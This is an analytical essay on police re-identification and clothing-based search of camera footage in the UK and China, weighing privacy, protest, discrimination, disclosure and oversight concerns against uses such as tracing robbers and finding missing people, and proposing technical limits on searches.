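The law in both countries leaves the police wide freedom to search footage by clothing, and such searches can harm people by revealing private facts about them. Suppose a camera films a woman in a green coat entering a hospital on a Tuesday morning. Other cameras film her outside a mosque on Friday and at the door of a block of flats on Saturday evening. Anyone nearby could have seen her at one of these places and learned almost nothing, but somebody who links the three sightings learns that she may be ill, is probably a Muslim and seems to know someone in the flats.

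Linking sightings also exposes friendships. Two people side by side on a crowded pavement are probably strangers, but if they appear within a few metres of each other on six cameras over two hours, they almost certainly know each other. The police then have the second person's route too, even if they have no interest in that person.

Re-identification can track the woman for a week only if she keeps wearing the green coat, but many people wear the same coat all winter.

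People seem to care about where the police watch them. In the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, 81% thought live facial recognition acceptable at airports, but only 44% thought so for hospitals, 38% for the areas around places of worship and 37% for residential streets. The survey asked about each place separately, whereas re-identification can link sightings of the same person across all of them.

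Defenders of the technology reply that the police have always been able to follow suspects. They argue that a detective who trailed the woman for a week would learn the same things, and that few people think detectives should stop doing this.

Cost used to limit how many people the police could follow. Following one person day and night with five officers at a time takes 120 hours of work a day, which costs £3,600 at a hypothetical £30 an hour. At the same rate, half an hour searching an index of camera footage costs £15, so the same money would pay for 240 searches. No force could afford to have officers follow 240 people on slight suspicion. With an index, the police also don't have to choose whom to follow in advance, because they can search later for anyone who walked past a camera.

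Searches that take little police time can also help victims of crime. Police do not assign surveillance teams to burglaries, but a victim benefits if an officer can trace the burglar in an afternoon. That benefit is a reason to allow a search of that length, but not a month-long one.

### Masks and marches

Covering the face makes facial recognition much harder, but a demonstrator's coat, shoes and build remain visible. If they put on a mask at the edge of the march, re-ID could link footage of them masked in the crowd to footage of them leaving a station unmasked twenty minutes earlier. A facial match or a registered travel card could then reveal their name.

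The police can reasonably reply that some people cover their faces because they intend to throw bottles, and that re-ID could help officers trace the person who threw one without stopping everybody nearby. In the Home Office survey, more people accepted live facial recognition at riots (79%) than at protests (64%).

A demonstrator can still defeat a search by clothing by changing coats in the crowd or marching in a group where everyone wears black. Organised groups plan for this, but someone attending their first march probably doesn't. Dressing alike also increases the chance that the software will link a bottle thrower's route to a peaceful marcher.

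Taking precautions against surveillance can attract attention. Fussey and Murray (2019) describe this problem in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, after observing six trials of live facial recognition. An officer may treat a person who avoids the cameras as suspicious, even if that person is only protecting their privacy. An officer who saw a marcher swap coats could easily find that suspicious too.

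Long storage adds to the risk. According to Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, police may keep protest footage for anywhere from 31 days to 50 years. At the upper end, they could search a recording of a 2026 march in 2076, using far better software than the marchers had reason to expect.

### Whether surveillance keeps people away

The best evidence on actual protests comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more of the technology, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. To test for causation, they used changes in the weather, since more people protest on fine days. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition.

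The study concerns face matching. It can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police had already detained the organisers. The effect could be far weaker in Britain, where peaceful demonstrators face much smaller risks.

Surveillance can also affect what people read. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views fell after newspapers revealed in June 2013 how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet, and the longer-term trend weakened too. Reading at home is very different from marching in a protest, but the study measured behaviour rather than asking people what they would do.

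The British evidence is about what people say they would do. The Home Office asked people how they would react if they knew the police were using live facial recognition in a particular public area. Of those asked, 67% said it would make no difference, 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say they would avoid the area or consider doing so.

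If 10,000 people were planning to march and answered in the same proportions, 400 would stay away and another 1,700 would consider staying away. This is only a rough guide, because the question didn't mention protest. Some people who don't mind the cameras while shopping might avoid a demonstration because of them, and committed campaigners might go regardless.

Deterrence also depends on people knowing about the surveillance. Of those who had heard of police facial recognition, only 11% had seen or heard of its use in their own area. Appearance search is even less noticeable because it runs on existing cameras and needs no van. Publicising it may deter some demonstrators, but keeping it quiet, which deters fewer, prevents the public from judging whether the searches are justified. Publishing narrow rules would be better than either, because marchers could then see that the police may search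 for someone who threw a bottle but not for everyone who attended.

### Dress and ethnicity as search terms

Any feature the software can recognise can become a search term, so clothing search can pick out a religious or ethnic group even if nobody designed it for that purpose. An officer using text search could type "woman in a headscarf" or "man in a turban". Chinese police have gone further by requesting a filter for Uyghurs in their specifications.

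However, police have long used such descriptions. If a witness says that a robber wore a turban, officers have to look for a man in a turban. A system that blocked this search would protect the robber without helping other Sikhs, and officers might stop more of them in the street instead.

The important distinction is whether a search starts from an incident or from a group. The same software can search for "the man in a turban who left the shop at 3.10 pm", who is one suspect, or for "every woman in a headscarf who used this station last week", which covers hundreds of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

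A supplier could block certain search terms, but officers could easily get around this. If the system blocks "hijab", an officer can try "black scarf over hair", or use a picture of a woman in a hijab to find other women in hijabs. Removing a database field for ethnicity has the same weakness. A block is still worth having because it prevents casual misuse and makes deliberate misuse harder to explain away. But a supervisor who regularly reads the searches is more likely to catch somebody searching for members of a particular group.

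JUSTICE wants the law to cover any policing tool that can "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile individuals or groups". This definition would include the headscarf search, even though it identifies nobody and may use no biometric data.

Discrimination can also come from where the police install the software. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) reports concerns that facial recognition reinforces existing suspicions and targets groups that already face more police control. The same can happen with clothing search. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies a year, searchable cameras cover 60 of them in the first and 20 in the second, and footage solves half of those it covers. The police then catch 30 robbers in the first district and 10 in the second. If they treat arrests as a measure of crime, they will send more cameras to the first district.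 The extra arrests do help victims there, so the remedy is to place cameras according to reported robberies instead of arrests.

### Finding out that software was involved

In the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers stopped and checked 22 people after a facial match, and the match was wrong for 14 of them. Those 14 could learn of the mistake when the officer checked their identity. Someone whom re-ID wrongly links to a robber's route gets no such check. Detectives might look up their address and travel records and then lose interest, or visit them weeks later and mention only "CCTV".

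Signs don't help much, since they tell passers-by about the cameras but not about the software. People in Britain can ask the police for their personal data, although the police can withhold it to protect an investigation. A re-ID index makes these requests harder to answer because its entries have no names. To find one person's data, the force would need a picture of that person and would have to search the footage for them. A request meant to protect privacy would therefore set off the kind of search that the person was worried about. It would also produce some sightings of strangers, which the force couldn't properly hand over.

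The person is therefore more likely to learn the truth if they are prosecuted. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose unused material that could reasonably be expected to help the defence or weaken the prosecution's case. Suppose the software showed an officer nine candidates and the officer accepted two. One of the other seven might be a second man in a red jacket who left the same shop a minute later. The defence needs to see his image, but the prosecution can disclose the list only if somebody saved it.

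A useful record of a search would contain the query, the cameras and hours covered, the software version, the ranked results as the officer saw them, and the officer's decision on each result. Without the software version, nobody could repeat the search and get the same list. Even if the police keep such a record, a defendant who pleads guilty early may never see it, and neither will a person whom the police investigated and dropped.

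The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement for British police to record their justification for consulting personal data. Forces must still log who consulted the data and when, so Statewatch overstates the change when it objects that the Act removed the requirement to keep logs. The loss of the justification is serious for clothing search, because the officer's name and the time would be the same whether the officer was looking for a robber or a former partner. China's video regulation, by contrast, requires operators to record the reason.

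His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary found problems with a similar tool, retrospective facial recognition, in a report published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage of the report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

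Re-ID invites the same mistakes, and its query images are more often blurred. A chain of sightings may also look more convincing than one facial match, because the times and places form a story. However, the 26 frontline officers whom Urquhart and Miranda interviewed in 2018 and 2019 were mostly sceptical of live facial recognition.

An auditor could test how well officers handle the results by checking a sample of past searches against evidence that the software didn't supply, such as bank card payments or confessions. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the auditor checks 100 links and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Auditors could also plant queries for people known to be absent from the footage and count how often an officer accepts a stranger as a match.

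It is unclear who would be responsible for oversight in the UK. The Home Office lists a "patchwork" of regulators and other bodies with some role, from the Information Commissioner to local police and crime commissioners. Gikay proposes a single place for complaints and redress, which would help a person who knows only that something went wrong. Statewatch opposes most police use of biometric technology, but says that if it continues, an oversight body should approve uses of live facial recognition and publish the number of requests, decisions and investigations each year. For appearance search, approving every query in advance would be excessive, but publishing annual figures would take little work.

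Fraser Sampson, a former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* (2026) that as the police become able to do more with biometrics, they will have to show the public what they are not doing. A promise that nobody searches for headscarves gives the public little assurance unless the system logs every search and officers can't switch the log off.

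### The case for using it

Re-ID can be less intrusive than searching a database of faces. The police can trace a robber's route without learning the name of anyone else in the footage or using the national collection of custody photographs. Statewatch points out that this collection includes many people who were never charged, and the inspectorate found that the police had kept some images they should have deleted. Searching one afternoon's footage and then deleting the index avoids both problems. The advantage largely disappears if the police keep the index for months or routinely search the database for the faces they find.

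Re-ID may also be particularly useful for finding missing people. If a man with dementia walks out of a care home after lunch, the staff know that he was wearing a brown cardigan and roughly when he left. Live facial recognition helps only if he passes a suitable camera after the police have added his photograph to a watchlist. A clothing search can start with the last half hour of footage from the nearest cameras. He also has little reason to object to a search that may save his life, and strangers whom the software matches by mistake come to little harm if officers are looking for someone to help.

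The technology could also clear innocent people. Suppose the police arrest a man for a robbery committed at 3.10 pm, and he says he was at a bus stop a mile away at the time. A search of footage from cameras near the bus stop could confirm this within minutes. A failed search would prove very little, because the software might have missed him or a bus might have blocked the view. At present only the police have the software, so his solicitor would have to ask them to search before the recordings are overwritten. A right to request such a search would make this benefit available in practice.

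The government's main evidence for its wider programme comes from facial recognition. According to the Home Office, a pilot of fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. The arrests are a solid result, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because crime may have changed for other reasons and the announcement gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. There are no equivalent figures for re-ID, only individual cases.

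The ICO supports police use of facial recognition and other biometric technologies if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, with effective safeguards. This approach seems right for appearance search too, but it doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the safeguards in a control room.

### Limits built into the system

The software could enforce them. Nguyen and colleagues' safeguards go furthest by making people hard to find, but they would also prevent the searches for the robber and the man with dementia. A more practical design would restrict how far each search can reach.

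The system could require a case number and a confirmed first sighting, then open only the cameras that the person could reach in the next ten minutes. Each further sighting the officer confirmed would open the next few cameras. To search the whole city, an officer would need somebody else's approval, similar to the independent authorisation that Gikay proposes for some uses of facial recognition. Officers would probably ask for an exception most often when a suspect had taken a taxi. Smaller searches also return fewer strangers, so the limit would protect privacy and improve accuracy.

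Another design would stop the system from linking embeddings from different days. Each morning it would generate a secret rotation and apply it to every embedding it stored that day. Rotating two embeddings by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged, so searches within the day would work as before. For example, q = (1, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. After a 90-degree rotation they become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their similarity is still 0.8.

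Suppose that q comes from Monday, when the system applied no rotation, and g from Tuesday, when it rotated every embedding by 90 degrees. The similarity between (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) is −0.6, so a search with Monday's picture no longer finds the same person on Tuesday. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with random rotations the similarity between embeddings from different days would be close to zero for almost everybody. If the system deletes the rotation at midnight, nobody can easily restore the link from the embeddings alone.

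This would prevent the police from following the woman in the green coat from the hospital to the mosque, while still letting them trace a robber on the day of the robbery. But an operator who still had both days' recordings could defeat it by computing new embeddings without the rotation. Someone with enough matched pictures of the same people from both days could also work out how the rotations differed. The design therefore works only if the video is deleted soon or kept under separate control.

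Critics object that the organisation that sets any such limit can also change it. Aberdeen's system went from counting pedestrians to searching for people in four years. The objection is fair if the police hold all the controls, but much weaker if another body has to approve changes and holds the key to older recordings, because a force would then need outside help to exceed its limits. Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wants the planned oversight body to have powers of audit, inspection and compliance. The body could use these powers to check that a system's settings match what the force has told the public.

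### What the public thinks

The most detailed British evidence on public attitudes is the Home Office survey of January 2025, which used a random sample from a standing panel and had a 40% response rate. Of those who responded, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Almost everyone (97%) thought it at least sometimes acceptable to compare a suspect's picture with police images after a crime, but only 36% thought it always acceptable.

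Support for the technology was much higher among people who trusted the police completely (81%) than among those who did not trust them at all (30%). Given a list of possible benefits, 71% of respondents chose finding missing or vulnerable people, while only 23% said that the technology made them feel safer. The most common concern was misuse or hacking (68%), while 49% worried about false identification and only 20% about bias.

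None of the published questions concerned re-ID or search by clothing, so we can't infer that the 64% who support facial recognition also support appearance search. They might prefer it because it needs no database of faces, or they might like it less once they learned that it can reconstruct a person's movements over an afternoon.

The Home Office later commissioned a public dialogue with groups who seldom answer consultations, and published the findings separately from its consultation response as *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue*. This dialogue was also about facial recognition, as was King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of over 2,000 adults in June 2025 that the university ran with Liberty. Police Scotland's consultation in Aberdeen did ask about searching by clothing, but its respondents were self-selected.

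A team including Fanqi Zeng and Pinghan Liang studied how security cameras affect people's sense of safety in China. They combined more than 22,000 government purchasing records for cameras from 2013 to 2017 with national household surveys from 2016 and 2018. According to the University of Oxford, higher spending on cameras went with a greater sense of safety and less fear of crime among locals. Migrants, which in Chinese research usually means people who have moved from another part of the country, felt safer only if they also had strong social ties. Ties to neighbours helped more than ties to people far away.

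The study links migrants' fear of crime to a wider insecurity that comes from their marginal position in Chinese institutions. Cameras don't give a newcomer secure housing or neighbours who will help in an emergency. Migrants might also feel that the cameras are there to watch them, but the study does not appear to have tested this.

People can feel safer under cameras and still object to what the police do with the footage. The study measured spending on cameras in general, and there is no sign that respondents were asked about re-ID. Most of the cameras it covered probably could not be used to search for people by clothing when the surveys took place.
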